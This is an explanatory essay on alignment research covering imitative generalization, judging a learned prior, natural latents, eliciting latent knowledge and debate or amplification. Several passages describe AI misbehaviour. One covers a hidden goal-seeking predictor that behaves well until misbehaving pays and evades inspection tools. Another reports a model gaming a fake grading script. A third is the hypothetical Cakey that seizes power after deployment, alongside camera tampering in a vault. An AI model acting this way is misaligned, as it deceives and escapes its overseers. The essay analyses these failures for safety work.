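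If nobody can write $z$ down, another network can represent it. The simplest such network takes a number $i$ and outputs the $i$th word of $z$. Christiano doubted that a flat text would work and preferred a tree. The top of the tree is a complicated object. The network can relate this object to slightly simpler ones, and those to simpler ones still, until it reaches something a person can read. The tree can be exponentially large because the network only has to produce one step at a time.

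A reader, jon_crescent, asked whether this brings back the problem the method was supposed to avoid. The AI assistants are networks too, so if they learned to help people with the old questions, using them on new questions would again require a network to handle unfamiliar material. Christiano replied that you should train separate assistants for the two sets, or train one on both.

Some passages of $z$ might also matter for new questions but never have come up for the old ones. Christiano argued that whoever evaluates the prior should find them, because the network that evaluates $z$ has an incentive to open any such passage to show that $z$ is more complicated than the old data require. He added that the network need not open every passage explicitly, as long as each one is covered somewhere in the tree of simpler questions.

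The same reader asked why assistants who can consult a huge $z$ shouldn't simply consult the original data. Christiano answered that they would still have to work out what to do with the data, at least as well as ordinary machine learning does. The reader thought the case for $z$ was clearer if $z$ is much smaller than the data, since you then have to process the data only once.

After Christiano came to expect that $z$ would resemble the ordinary network's weights, he decided to start with an easier version of the problem, in which people have time to examine all of $z$ in detail. He expected that if this worked, extending it to people with limited time would be straightforward. That seems optimistic, given the difficulties in judging $z$.

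### Why judging is harder than reading

You can label a photograph of a dog using only the passages about similar-looking dogs, but to judge the prior you have to evaluate the entire background model, including unrelated parts such as those about tomatoes. *Learning the smooth prior* (2022) explains why this is hard. Geoffrey Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote most of the document in January 2021, and it also contains an exchange with Rohin Shah and comments by Evan Hubinger.

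Irving takes it for granted that $z$ will be a network that produces statements, since nobody believes a giant wall of text is the right form. He would attach probabilities to the statements and let people ask follow-up questions, such as what "fluffy" means. The prior is then, most simply, the probability that everything the network would state is true. If the statements are $s_1,\dots,s_N$, you can always write this as

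$$P(s_1,\dots,s_N)=P(s_1)\,P(s_2\mid s_1)\,P(s_3\mid s_1,s_2)\cdots P(s_N\mid s_1,\dots,s_{N-1}).$$

The formula splits the judgment into factors, but each factor depends on more statements than the one before. For the last factor, a person has to know how likely one statement is given all the others. You could drop these conditions only if the statements were independent, and they aren't.

Irving's example starts with five statements. Four describe a husky as a big, fluffy, wolflike dog in slightly different words, and the fifth is that tomatoes are usually red. Suppose each has a probability of 0.9. The four husky statements make nearly the same claim, so they are almost certain to be true or false together. The tomato statement is unrelated to them.

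| Statements | Probability if all were independent | Actual probability, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| One husky statement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All four husky statements | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| All four, plus tomatoes | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The mistake is modest with five statements, but it can be large with 10,000. If each statement has a probability of 99 percent and they are all independent, together they lower the log prior by about 100 nats. If they all restate one claim, they lower it by 0.01 nats. In the husky example, which uses invented numbers, the dog rule's entire lead over the snow rule was 30 nats, so misjudging which statements overlap could easily decide which background model scores higher.

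Irving's example also shows that you can't sort the statements into groups and treat each group as a single claim, independent of the others. Language models represent sentences as points in a continuous space, and you can move in small steps from the husky sentence to the tomato sentence. Each sentence along the way is closely related to its neighbors, but the two ends are unrelated, so there is no natural place to draw a boundary.

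*Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that Bowman and colleagues had already done something similar with a language model. The sentences between two endpoints were almost always grammatical, and nearby ones often shared a topic. But in one place, "i can't do it" came right before "i can do it". If $z$ produced both as assertions, the probability that everything in $z$ was true would be zero, which is a problem for anyone trying to compute a prior.

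People do form opinions about whole books. Irving thinks they do this by choosing a few statements whose connections they can keep track of. But an adversary could choose the statements instead, selecting claims that seem independent but overlap, and so make a good background model look implausible.

### Comparing instead of scoring

In Barnes's procedure, people only have to compare background models. If two versions share everything except one statement, the shared part cancels:

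$$\frac{P(s',R)}{P(s,R)}=\frac{P(s'\mid R)}{P(s\mid R)},$$

where $R$ is everything they have in common. A search that changes one statement at a time would never need the total.

This simplifies the task, but a person still has to know which parts of $R$ are relevant to the change. Small errors also add up. If people overrate each of 1,000 successive changes by 0.05 nats, they will have overrated the final background model by 50 nats. A consistent preference for statements that sound reasonable would cause errors to accumulate like this, while random errors would mostly cancel.

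### Whether small judgments add up to a large one

Shah thought an ordinary debate could establish the prior. One debater might claim that a text has a probability of $10^{-30}$, with $10^{-13}$ for the first half and $10^{-17}$ for the second half given the first. The other might reply that the second figure should be $10^{-11}$, which makes the total $10^{-24}$. They would keep splitting the disputed part until they disagreed about a single sentence. One of them would then argue that the sentence has a probability of 0.99 and that nothing else in the text materially changes this.

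Irving replied that Shah had assumed a person could reach the total from judgments about one or two statements at a time. Shah thought the last step would lead into more debate, in which both sides could quote the rest of the text. Irving did not think this settled the question. Even if there is a debate that people can judge for one kind of question, one may not exist for every kind, and neither of them could say what the transcripts would look like.

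Irving called the general hope the *n-way assumption*. The assumption is that you can compute the prior of the whole from the probabilities of all groups of $n$ statements, for some fairly small $n$. He said he didn't know how to do the computation.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that the assumption can't be literally true. In one version of the example, you have three statements about a roll, and you know the probability of every pair.

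| The three statements about the roll | Each alone | Any two together | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 1 or 2; it is 1 or 3; it is 1 or 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| It is 1 or 2; it is 1 or 3; it is 2 or 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The statements can all be true together in only one of the two rows, but someone who looks only at single statements and pairs cannot tell the rows apart. A dishonest debater could cite the pairs accurately and still mislead a judge about the total.

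Larger groups don't remove the problem. Suppose you flip ten fair coins and make eleven statements. The first ten are that each coin came up heads, and the last is either that the number of heads is even or that it is odd. Any ten of these statements have a joint probability of 1 in 1,024, whichever version of the last one you chose. But all eleven together have a probability of 1 in 1,024 if you chose "even" and zero if you chose "odd". The same construction works for any $n$.

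Shah worried that as AI systems become more capable, they will eventually find whatever false arguments the n-way assumption allows. He saw three possible solutions, which were to show that no such arguments exist, show that a slightly wrong prior does little harm, or increase $n$ as the systems improve. Irving told Shah he was not sure the method works at all, but he leaned toward a weaker form of the first solution. He argued that an assumption that is only approximately true does not necessarily give a clever enough opponent something to exploit. He compared it to well-designed computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers but keeps the errors within a proven bound, so even a very intelligent opponent cannot find an input that exceeds it. To use this defense, researchers would need to know how the n-way assumption fails and how much margin for error to allow.

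The die and the coins are artificial examples, and nobody has shown that statements about the real world often have this structure. But even if it is rare, that would be less reassuring than usual, because the search looks for whichever $z$ scores best. It therefore tends to favor unusual combinations of statements that mistakenly get too high a prior.

Replying to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving said that even if interpretability tools could show what a model is thinking, some of the content would be statistical, and he could not see how to convey it to people without some simplifying assumption. He considered this a fundamental issue that was hard to get around, but saw two routes to safety. Probabilities computed from small groups of statements might be accurate enough that their errors fall within the safety margins. Or researchers might make up for what imitative generalization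 leaves out by solving the original problem, eliciting latent knowledge, and restricting the model to acting on knowledge people can interpret.

### Contradictions spread over many conversations

Irving had suspected that the best version of imitative generalization would be debate with *cross-examination*, in which a debater can question separate copies of its opponent and expose inconsistent answers. While writing, he came to doubt this, because a good prior also has to be consistent across questions that never appear in the same debate.

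He borrowed an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, without vouching for the economics. Suppose government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. An AI system that supports stimulus in one conversation and a higher minimum wage in another can give whichever answer about supply suits the policy it is supporting. Cross-examination would catch the contradiction only if both policies came up in the same debate.

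The same thing can happen with probabilities. If only one of 100 estimates of a quantity can be right, a system that discusses a few of them at a time might still give each one it discusses a probability of 10 percent. No single conversation would look wrong, but the probabilities would add up to 1,000 percent. Ordinary debate has no step for correcting this, but Irving argued that imitative generalization, if it worked, would have to sample from the whole range of estimates, detect the excess and reduce it.

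Hubinger proposed letting a debater point out what its opponent would have answered to an entirely different question. This would catch the contradiction about supply, because a person can understand it once the two answers are side by side, but it would miss an inconsistency spread over too many statements for a short summary to convey.

### Something harmful inside the background model

The danger discussed so far is that people misjudge an inaccurate $z$. Chantiel, a reader of Christiano's post, suggested that $z$ could also contain something that behaves well until it would benefit from misbehaving. If an ordinary network's prior can favor a predictor with hostile aims, that predictor would have a reason to steer the system toward a $z$ that hides the same aims. Chantiel could think of only two defenses. The system might not be capable enough to do this, or people might have tools good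 enough to verify that $z$ is safe, though anything trying to hide in $z$ would also try to look safe to those tools.

This version of the worry assumes that the system doing the search already has aims of its own, but a milder version doesn't. Suppose the most accurate network for some part of $z$ works by planning toward a goal. People might accept it under a dull label such as "traffic forecast" because its outputs look right and nobody has inspected how it works. The score wouldn't reveal the problem, because a harmful process that predicts well doesn't lower the likelihood, and it lowers the prior only if people inspect that part and notice the process. Even an uninspected part that only reports a number can do serious damage if the number is wrong for one crucial plan.

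Hiding something in $z$ is harder when $z$ is text, but still possible. Charlie Steiner suggested to Christiano that a long text might carry patterns that influence a network without looking much like human writing. Christiano replied that $z$ is only ever given to a person. A meaningless string would therefore be useless unless it affected the network that predicts people's judgments but not the people themselves. Researchers have used gradients to find strings like this, which look random but change a language model's behavior. In Barnes's procedure, people keep judging the current $z$ as the search goes on, which should expose a string that works only on the network.

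Readable text can be harder to deal with. Besides the advice to use words such as "Quantum", *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* reports another harmful leftover, an instruction telling the model that it was "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". This made the model copy the wrong answer from a fake grading program more often when a question included one as its hint. The researchers never saw GEPA write a completely uninterpretable prompt, and they think a careful person could probably spot odd leftovers like this one. That seems reasonable for a page of instructions, but much less so for a background model the size of a network.

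The researchers also found that a harmful habit may leave no trace in the text. In an early version of the word-puzzle task, the model was supposed to criticize its own work but often failed to, even before any optimization, so the instructions did not have to mention this habit. The researchers fixed this by demanding the criticism more forcefully. In imitative generalization, $z$ likewise only has to contain what its readers need to be told, so inspecting it would not reveal a bias that people, or the AI assistants reading for them, already had.

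## When the best background model has no place for human concepts

Christiano and colleagues argue that imitative generalization can fail even if the search succeeds, people can judge what it finds, and the winning background model contains no hidden harmful content. They would like $z$ to add to what people know while leaving familiar ideas in place, so that someone who learns how the vault's transistors behave can still think about diamonds and robbers. But the $z$ that best predicts the footage may contain nothing that corresponds to either.

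The objection has four steps:

1. To be competitive, people using $z$ must predict the footage about as well as a freely trained network would.
2. The $z$ that lets them do this may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber".
3. People who adopt it can then predict what the camera will show, but they can't use it to answer their own questions about the diamond.
4. If they fall back on watching the predicted footage and judging it in their old way, they are doing what the human simulator does, and a network that learns to imitate their answers will do the same.

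If $z$ contains the fact that a certain current freezes the camera's picture, people can recognize tampering because they know what a camera is. If the same fact were written in unfamiliar variables, people could still use it to predict a frozen picture, but they would not know anything was wrong. A variable could also keep its name while its meaning changes. For example, "diamond" might come to track whether the pixels look like a diamond. Christiano and colleagues consider this just as bad as losing the variable, and worse if nobody notices.

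### Finding object D in the Game of Life

The Game of Life also makes this objection precise. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. In the version that Christiano and colleagues work out, the blocks whose totals people see measure 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and part of the people's theory of objects looks like this:

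| Object | Live cells | Behavior | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Forms when objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | An Active region becomes Stable on 10 percent of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | An Active region decays to A on 5 percent of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | An Active region emits a D on 2 percent of steps |

Suppose these people are given the exact cell rules as $z$, along with a probability for every possible starting board. With enough computation, they can predict the totals as accurately as possible. But if we ask them whether there is a D at location $\ell$ at time $t$, they will find nothing called "D" in $z$.

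They could answer by translation if they knew that a D is what Life enthusiasts call a glider, five live cells that crawl diagonally across the board. A glider cycles through four arrangements in each of four directions, so the translation is a list of 16 small patterns to look for. Or they could add up the cells in each block and apply their old theory to the totals. Let $c$ stand for a complete history of the cells, $P(c)$ for the probability that $z$ assigns to it given the observations, and $P_H$ for a judgment made with the old theory. The two answers are:

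$$\text{translation: } \sum_c P(c)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{glider at } \ell, t \text{ in } c] \qquad \text{simulation: } \sum_c P(c)\,P_H(\text{D at } \ell, t \mid \text{totals in } c)$$

These agree as long as the totals are a good guide to the cells. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which came out of a week's work with Christiano on mismatched world models, describes a case where they aren't. The people in it see even less, because each of their blocks is 10 million cells on a side and they look at the board only once every 100 million steps. They divide the world into gliders, "still life" that never changes, and "soup" that churns.

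These people want to know whether a distant region is empty, so they send a glider through it and build thick walls of still life to protect the glider on its way. An adversary converts part of a wall into a soup that regulates its own cell count, so the totals stay constant while something passes through and shifts the glider. Someone who translates from the cells reports the soup, but someone who works from the totals reports that the wall is intact, and everyone trusts the result of the experiment.

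Translation was easy for a glider because the pattern is tiny, but as patterns get larger, the translation grows faster than the human theory. Suppose there are ten objects with one pattern each and that every cell takes one bit to specify. Suppose also that the human theory takes 5,000 bits plus a few more to record each object's size. These numbers are invented, but they show how the order can reverse:

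| Cells in each pattern | Length of the translation | Length of the human theory |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90 bits | 5,032 bits |
| 100 | 1,000 bits | 5,066 bits |
| 1,000 | 10,000 bits | 5,100 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 bits | 5,199 bits |

The translation becomes longer once each pattern has a little over 500 cells. This assumes that the patterns have no shorter description. An object made of repeated parts would need far fewer bits. A physical example like this also can't grow forever, because the physical world has finite complexity, but Christiano and colleagues expect other kinds of mismatch to lengthen the translation too.

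Imitative generalization gives simulation a further advantage, because people already know the old theory and $z$ does not have to include it. A translation has to be in $z$, but the search does little to favor adding one. Adding the claim "a D is this pattern of cells" leaves the predicted totals unchanged, so the likelihood stays the same. It can't raise the prior either, since two claims together are never more probable than one of them alone. You could add questions about objects to the known data, but people can only supply trustworthy answers where the totals are a good guide, and the old theory predicts those answers as well as a translation does.

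### Settling for a less accurate background model

You could avoid the problem by accepting a $z$ that predicts somewhat less well but still includes diamonds. A reviewer of the announcement of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2021 work found it strange to discard a proposal because of one counterexample. The reviewer would rank proposals by how likely they are to reduce the chance of misalignment, and asked what the researchers would do if very capable AI were two years away and they had no solution that worked in the worst case. By the reviewer's standard, imitative generalization could be well worth using even if some possible $z$ would defeat it.

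How much the lost accuracy matters depends on who chooses the plans. If people with $z$ run the vault themselves, a weaker $z$ makes them worse at stopping thieves, but they are unlikely to stumble on a trick that relies on physics they don't know. If a stronger system chooses the plans and people with $z$ only check them, the system can exploit any fact missing from $z$. Christiano and colleagues want a reporter for that stronger system, so even a modest loss of accuracy could leave the blind spot they are trying to remove.

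They also mention a compromise in which gradient descent learns only narrow subjects, such as transistors, while people keep their own understanding of everything larger. This would require working out how to combine such models and how narrow each must be to be safe. They set the idea aside because they are preparing for the case where broad, incomprehensible models turn out to be extremely useful. That reason doesn't show that narrow models would fail.

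### Using the human prior to protect familiar concepts

People could also assign a low prior to any $z$ that has no place for diamonds. But this penalty is fixed, so with enough data, a slightly better fit on each example outweighs it. A strict rule against such models would hold regardless of the amount of data, but it would reduce accuracy.

The Game of Life example gives a sense of the cost. According to the human theory, an Active region emits a D on 2 percent of steps, and nobody can tell which ones. Someone who knew every cell could tell. On average, predicting with the 2 percent figure instead loses

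$$-0.02\ln 0.02-0.98\ln 0.98\approx 0.098 \text{ nats}$$

per step, or about 98 nats over 1,000 steps for a single Active region. This is an upper limit, since people who see only totals can't work out every cell even with the right rules.

It is also hard to say what counts as keeping a concept. People could attach the old theory of objects to the exact cell rules and feed it the predicted totals. The resulting $z$ has a variable called D and loses no accuracy, but it is the human simulator. To rule it out, people could require that D help produce the totals instead of being calculated from them. But if all the predictions have to go through people's coarse objects, the predictions become less accurate. People could instead require that D match the correct cell pattern, but then they need the translation.

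The human prior works better when people's theory is merely incomplete. The people in *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* have never heard of a glider gun, a structure that produces gliders indefinitely. They would mistake one for soup and give it almost no chance of producing a billion gliders. A $z$ that introduced guns as a new kind of object would correct this without changing their other beliefs. The objection applies when no series of such additions would let people predict as well as the best predictor.

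### Whether good predictors keep the concepts anyway

The second step of the objection is only that the best $z$ *may* lack human concepts, and there is some reason to think it usually wouldn't. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the things a word could refer to before they hear it. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognize, and different networks largely converge on similar ones.

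Their paper asks when this kind of agreement is guaranteed. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same world, and each model contains *latents*, variables that nobody observes directly. Call Alice's latent $\Lambda_A$ and Bob's $\Lambda_B$, and let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world that both of them make predictions about. The theorem has two assumptions:

- **Agreement:** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to $X_1$ and $X_2$.
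- **Mediation:** each latent explains everything that connects the two parts, so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once you know $\Lambda_A$, and also once you know $\Lambda_B$.

Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure of this if and only if her latent also satisfies **redundancy**, meaning that $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine $\Lambda_A$ on their own. They call a latent *natural* if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

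Temperature is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, you can measure the temperature very accurately from any sizable region, and the details of distant regions are otherwise nearly independent. A model that fully explains what these regions have in common must therefore have variables that determine the temperature, even if the person using it has never thought of temperature as a quantity.

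*stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a commentary on the paper, proves the central theorem in the language of information theory, where the reasoning can be very short. Write $H$ for uncertainty and $I$ for shared information. Since you can calculate $\Lambda_A$ from either part of the world,

$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)=I(\Lambda_A;\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)\le I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda_B)=0.$$

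Once you know Bob's latent, the two parts share no further information, so no uncertainty about Alice's latent remains. Redundancy is also necessary because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if each part alone is enough to determine it.

If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, noting the median result, and then flipping it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always reveals the first batch's median, unless the coin is close to fair, and the average remaining uncertainty about that median is 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. An earlier version of the theory used a looser, stochastic kind of natural latent, which gave less satisfying guarantees.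 The post introducing *Natural Latents* reports a proof that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does.

Natural latents do not always exist, but a glider crossing an otherwise empty region is a good candidate. The cells at an early moment and the cells at a later moment each reveal its course. The complete state of the board at some time in between separates the two, so by the theorem it determines where the glider is, and so does a $z$ that tracks every cell.

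This only partly answers the objection, because nobody doubted that the exact cells determine where the gliders are. The difficulty was finding the translation and preferring it to simulation, and the theorem doesn't limit the translation's length. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

The SmartVault raises another problem. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the pictures from two cameras, redundancy means that you can read a natural latent off either picture. After perfect tampering both cameras show a diamond, so this latent tells you what the cameras show, which people already knew. To capture whether the diamond is there, you would need to choose parts of the world that the tampering does not affect, such as two regions of the diamond itself. But then people's predictions about those regions have to match $z$'s,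 and they don't when the thief uses a trick that people can't conceive of. You might establish the correspondence in ordinary cases, where the predictions do match, and carry it over to the hard ones. But the human simulator also fits the ordinary cases, so you would need some other evidence that you had carried over the right correspondence.

Most of the evidence that networks converge comes from networks trained on text and photographs made by people. These networks may share human concepts because they learned from human material, so a predictor trained mostly on voltages and sensor readings might learn different ones. Convergence makes a bad mismatch less likely, which is a good reason to try the method, but a worst-case argument still holds as long as a mismatch is possible.

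### Studying the background model until it makes sense

People can also study how $z$ works. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the source code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it, along with a computer that can run the code and software that turns the result into video, so that we could watch ourselves walking around and talking. Discovering the rules in that code through ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years. With a running copy to examine, we might need only a few years to find out which parts of the program correspond to everyday things, and the right answer might "click into place" once we found it.

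This is convincing when $z$ resembles physics. People could follow the light from the diamond through the lens to the pixels, and in a tampered vault they would find that the pixels came from somewhere else. Christiano and colleagues agree that a purely physical mismatch would be an unusually favorable case. Scientists are good at tracing how new structures give rise to familiar ones, and might even outperform gradient descent here.

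A correct correspondence has to preserve the reason things look the way they do, but it doesn't require $z$ to contain an object for every human word. Suppose $z$ describes only fields that change constantly, and you ask whether this is the chair you were sitting on a minute ago. The right answer is yes if the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. If someone replaced it with a carefully chosen copy, "it's just the same chair" would be wrong, even if the replacement relied on principles you don't understand.

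Some concepts are too confused for this to settle much. People who believe that miasma causes flu might ask whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests fell ill. If a virus spread among the guests, "yes" is probably the closest answer, because something real produced the pattern they attribute to miasma. If someone poisoned the guests, the answer should be "no". Christiano and colleagues would not count a mistake about miasma against a proposal, because questions about miasma are not narrow.

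For clear concepts, they still want a description of how people would recognize the right correspondence in any $z$ they might receive, and they do not have one. A natural test is to check that it makes no difference whether you translate before or after predicting. Let $C$ translate a state of $z$ into human terms, let $F_z$ move that state forward in time, and let $F_H$ do the same with the human theory. The test is then

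$$C(F_z(s))=F_H(C(s)).$$

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* shows how a false correspondence could pass the test. If $C$ translates every board as an empty one, it passes because an empty board stays empty. $C$ could also represent the whole world as a computer that calculates what comes next and is built from objects whose behavior people predict well. People would spot the empty board at once, but they might have trouble with subtler versions. The human simulator is even harder to reject on sight because it uses people's own theory to describe the world, so its description always fits that theory. People therefore can't rely on their sense that a correspondence makes sense to them.

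The danger is greatest when $z$ has no recognizable physical objects in it. The correct translation could then be more complicated than the predictor, so a reporter could easily invent the structure that people hoped to find. As Christiano and colleagues concede, people would again have something that predicts very well and no way to tell which reporter is correct. They do not expect anyone to have time to study a real $z$ thoroughly, but they want to know that a team of people with AI assistants could do it in principle, because the standard that team applied could then be used to train a reporter.

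### Learning the knowledge first and translating it afterward

The authors accept the objection but keep imitative generalization as one step in a larger plan. They illustrate the plan with Cakey, an imaginary AI trained to bake cakes that people rate from 1 to 10. Once Cakey is smart enough, it seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes a 10 for the rest of time. To get the benefit of what Cakey would have learned without building Cakey, they propose to:

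1. use imitative generalization to search for instructions that would let an amplified human bake equally good cakes;
2. find a translation from the model of the world in those instructions to human concepts, such as whether people are alive;
3. have an amplified human use that model and the translation to score possible futures, favoring those that keep people safe, preserve their options and leave the larger questions to people in the future;
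4. train a reward model on the scores and use it to train a safer version of Cakey.

The second step is there because the most useful instructions might amount to "Run this physics simulation, it's great." Imitative generalization would then provide everything needed to bake the cakes, but nobody could use the simulation to check whether a plan harmed anyone.

Cakey is an agent with its own goal, so training it in the ordinary way and then translating what it knows could be dangerous. Christiano and colleagues explain that this danger led Christiano to the problem. He worried that gradient descent would produce a capable system that pursued its own goals, and looked to imitative generalization as a way to learn what such a system knows without creating it. The mismatch in concepts then emerged as the most obvious obstacle. If the agent's goal concerns something simple in its own terms, such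 as what the sensors record, people could have its entire model of the world and still be unable to tell whether its plans were dangerous.

Imitative generalization might also make the translation easier to find. A trained network may contain a smaller model of the world and a planner that uses it. A reporter attached to the whole network would have to find a way to reach the inner model. The paper expresses the hope that a search for $z$ would find the inner model directly, since it should be simpler than a network containing both the model and the planner. An amplified human would then have to use the model as effectively as the planner did. The paper leaves open whether the mismatch in concepts is 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge, because it is very uncertain how hard it will be to deal with optimizers inside networks.

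The plan requires less of $z$ than Barnes did. She wanted the human prior to penalize an instruction to trust a large network, and an instruction to run an opaque simulation is hard to distinguish from that. If people accept the simulation instruction because it predicts well, the human prior no longer protects them much, and they depend on the translation to find out what the simulation implies. Christiano and colleagues believe much of the plan's difficulty lies in the translation step. Even if every step worked, the new Cakey might still behave well throughout training and seize power after deployment.

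## Using the judgment of people helped by AI as the standard

The amplified human in Christiano's larger plan needs a translation that someone has already found. Another proposal instead uses the amplified human's judgment to define terms, so that a term applies to a situation exactly when a person with enough honest AI help would say it does. For example, the diamond counts as being on the pedestal if someone who could investigate for as long as necessary, with assistants who withheld nothing, would conclude that it is.

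Write $H_b(q,s)$ for the answer a person gives to question $q$ about situation $s$ after receiving help that costs $b$ units of computation. The standard is the answer the person settles on as the help increases:

$$\text{correct answer}=\lim_{b\to\infty}H_b(q,s).$$

A confused concept may have no such answer, because people might keep changing their minds or reach different conclusions depending on which argument they heard first. This should happen less often with narrow questions.

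A reporter that gave the limiting answer would be fine, even if it worked by predicting a person's judgment. But actual labels come from people with limited help, and a reporter that learns to predict those people will repeat any mistakes the help did not correct.

Requiring honest help from AI assistants is also circular, because getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows is the original problem. The main proposals for providing this help try to avoid the circularity by training the assistants only on tasks that people can check once the tasks are split into small enough pieces.

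### How the help would work

In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives them to AI assistants. To find out whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the person might ask whether light from the pedestal reaches the lens, and whether anything altered the picture between the lens and the screen. A new model then learns to imitate the answers the person and assistants reach together. Copies of that model become the assistants for the next round, which can start from harder questions than the last.

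In debate, the two AI systems try to expose mistakes in each other's arguments. They argue about smaller and smaller claims until they reach one that the human judge can check.

Christiano and colleagues concede that there may be no safe way to train such assistants. They assume for the sake of argument that there is, and that the assistants describe what they find as honestly as they can. Christiano had looked for obstacles to debate and amplification, and he thought the most severe were those that remain even under these assumptions.

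### Better labels, better imitators

The simplest way to improve on an observer's judgment is to ask the person who operated the vault, as in the earlier example of the camera with a hundred software flaws. The operator's plan uses only concepts the observer already has, so a reporter that reasons thoroughly with those concepts can match the operator's labels.

Perfect reasoning would take an impossible amount of computation, but the reporter only has to reason as well as it can from the predicted video. In the case Christiano and colleagues construct, the operator's tricks cause this reporter to err only when they also cause the predictor to err. The direct translator then gives the wrong answer too, so no label gives it an advantage over this reporter.

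The next strategy gives people new concepts. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, including reading, weighing arguments and running experiments. AI assistants would do this much faster and teach the results to the operator, who could then design a trick around a previously unknown fact about transistors. A reporter limited to the old concepts would label that trick incorrectly, but one that simulated the newly educated operator would label it correctly.

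| Who supplies the labels | Tampering they can recognize | Reporter that matches them without translating | What still fools that reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| An observer | Blatant tampering | Simulates the observer | A trick the observer overlooks |
| The operator | Tricks a person could devise | Reasons as well as it can with existing human concepts | A trick based on facts people lack |
| An operator taught by AI assistants | Tricks based on anything the assistants managed to explain | Simulates the best-informed person | A trick based on what the assistants could not explain |

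The human simulator still fits the labels after each change because it copies whoever supplies them. Better labels still help, since each row of the table requires a more sophisticated trick than the one before. The danger disappears only if the best-informed person knows everything relevant that the predictor has learned. Simulating that person then gives the same answers as translating.

The problem remains even if an assistant is allowed to change people's minds only with truthful evidence, such as a video of the vault from another camera angle. A plan that tampers with everything the assistant can observe would spoil that evidence as well.

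### Whether explaining costs more than learning

The standard depends on whether assistants can pass on the predictor's knowledge with a reasonable amount of computation. Gradient descent can change the predictor in any way that improves its predictions, while assistants can improve people's understanding only through steps that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues see no reason why the two processes should acquire the same knowledge for the same amount of computation. Either might need less for a particular kind of knowledge, but their objection requires only one kind that gradient descent learns with much less. A search for high-scoring plans could then find a plan that exploits this difference.

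They illustrate this with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of folded proteins. They compare a more powerful successor with a model that can also explain, step by step, why a protein folds as it does. The second model might cost far more to train. If most of biology were like this, the best way to learn about it would be to train large networks, and people might understand nothing about those networks except that their predictions were good.

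This is an intuition about the effort required, presented without measurements to support it. It also concerns passing on all of the predictor's knowledge, while a person judging one plan may need only a small part, such as the fact that a certain current corrupts the camera's memory. That should make explaining less work, but it doesn't make it easier to train an assistant to learn this fact and identify it as relevant.

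Making a network reason in words wouldn't necessarily close the gap either. Suppose the parts of a network can communicate only in English. If people train each part to do a step they understand, they know why the whole process should work, but it will probably be about as limited as debate or amplification. If gradient descent instead adjusts the messages until the whole network predicts well, people can read every message and still not know why the sequence leads to a good prediction.

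To illustrate how the gap would affect a developer with 110 units of computation, suppose that explaining a body of knowledge takes ten times as much computation as learning it by gradient descent.

| How the developer spends it | Predictor | Assistants | Predictor that the assistants could fully explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything on the predictor | 100 | 10 | One trained with 1 unit |
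| Enough on assistants to keep up | 10 | 100 | One trained with 10 units |

The first arrangement is competitive, but its predictor has learned a great deal that nobody can explain. The second avoids this problem, but a rival who ignores safety can train a predictor with 11 times as much computation.

Murphy, a former software engineer who works on AI safety, had expected the case against debate and amplification to rest on a fatal flaw in their game theory. In *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (2022), he explains that he found only that they might need a lot of computation, which left him more optimistic about both. ("ELK" is short for eliciting latent knowledge, and "IDA" for iterated distillation and amplification, another name for iterated amplification.)

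Murphy argues that a well-designed system would give the reporter enough computation to keep up with the vault's AI. Alternatively, he suggests, developers could use debate to train the vault's AI itself, with AI systems arguing about which actions to take and a human judge deciding. He also finds it odd to worry about competition when the story is about guarding your own diamond, since you lose nothing if someone else protects theirs more cheaply. He imagines an owner at a yacht party admitting that his vault held a photograph in front of the camera while his diamond disappeared, and his friends reminding him that he refused to pay five times as much for a vault based on debate.

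Murphy accepts that cost may matter a great deal when companies are racing to build powerful AI, and he guesses that this is what the authors had in mind. His point about the underfunded reporter is good. If the extra cost were only fivefold, many owners should pay it, and a government could require them to. Using debate to choose the actions would also remove the stronger system whose plans nobody can follow. The vault could then no longer use any plan whose merits the debaters couldn't explain, much as if people with a background model ran it themselves.

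The standard might not work even with an unlimited budget. People and their assistants might never discover some of the facts that gradient descent finds, however long they worked. Assuming that they would discover everything relevant comes close to assuming that the problem is already solved. They would also supply only finitely many labels, so a model trained on those labels could still learn something other than their judgment. And a very long deliberation might produce reasoning that pursues its own goals and takes over the process.

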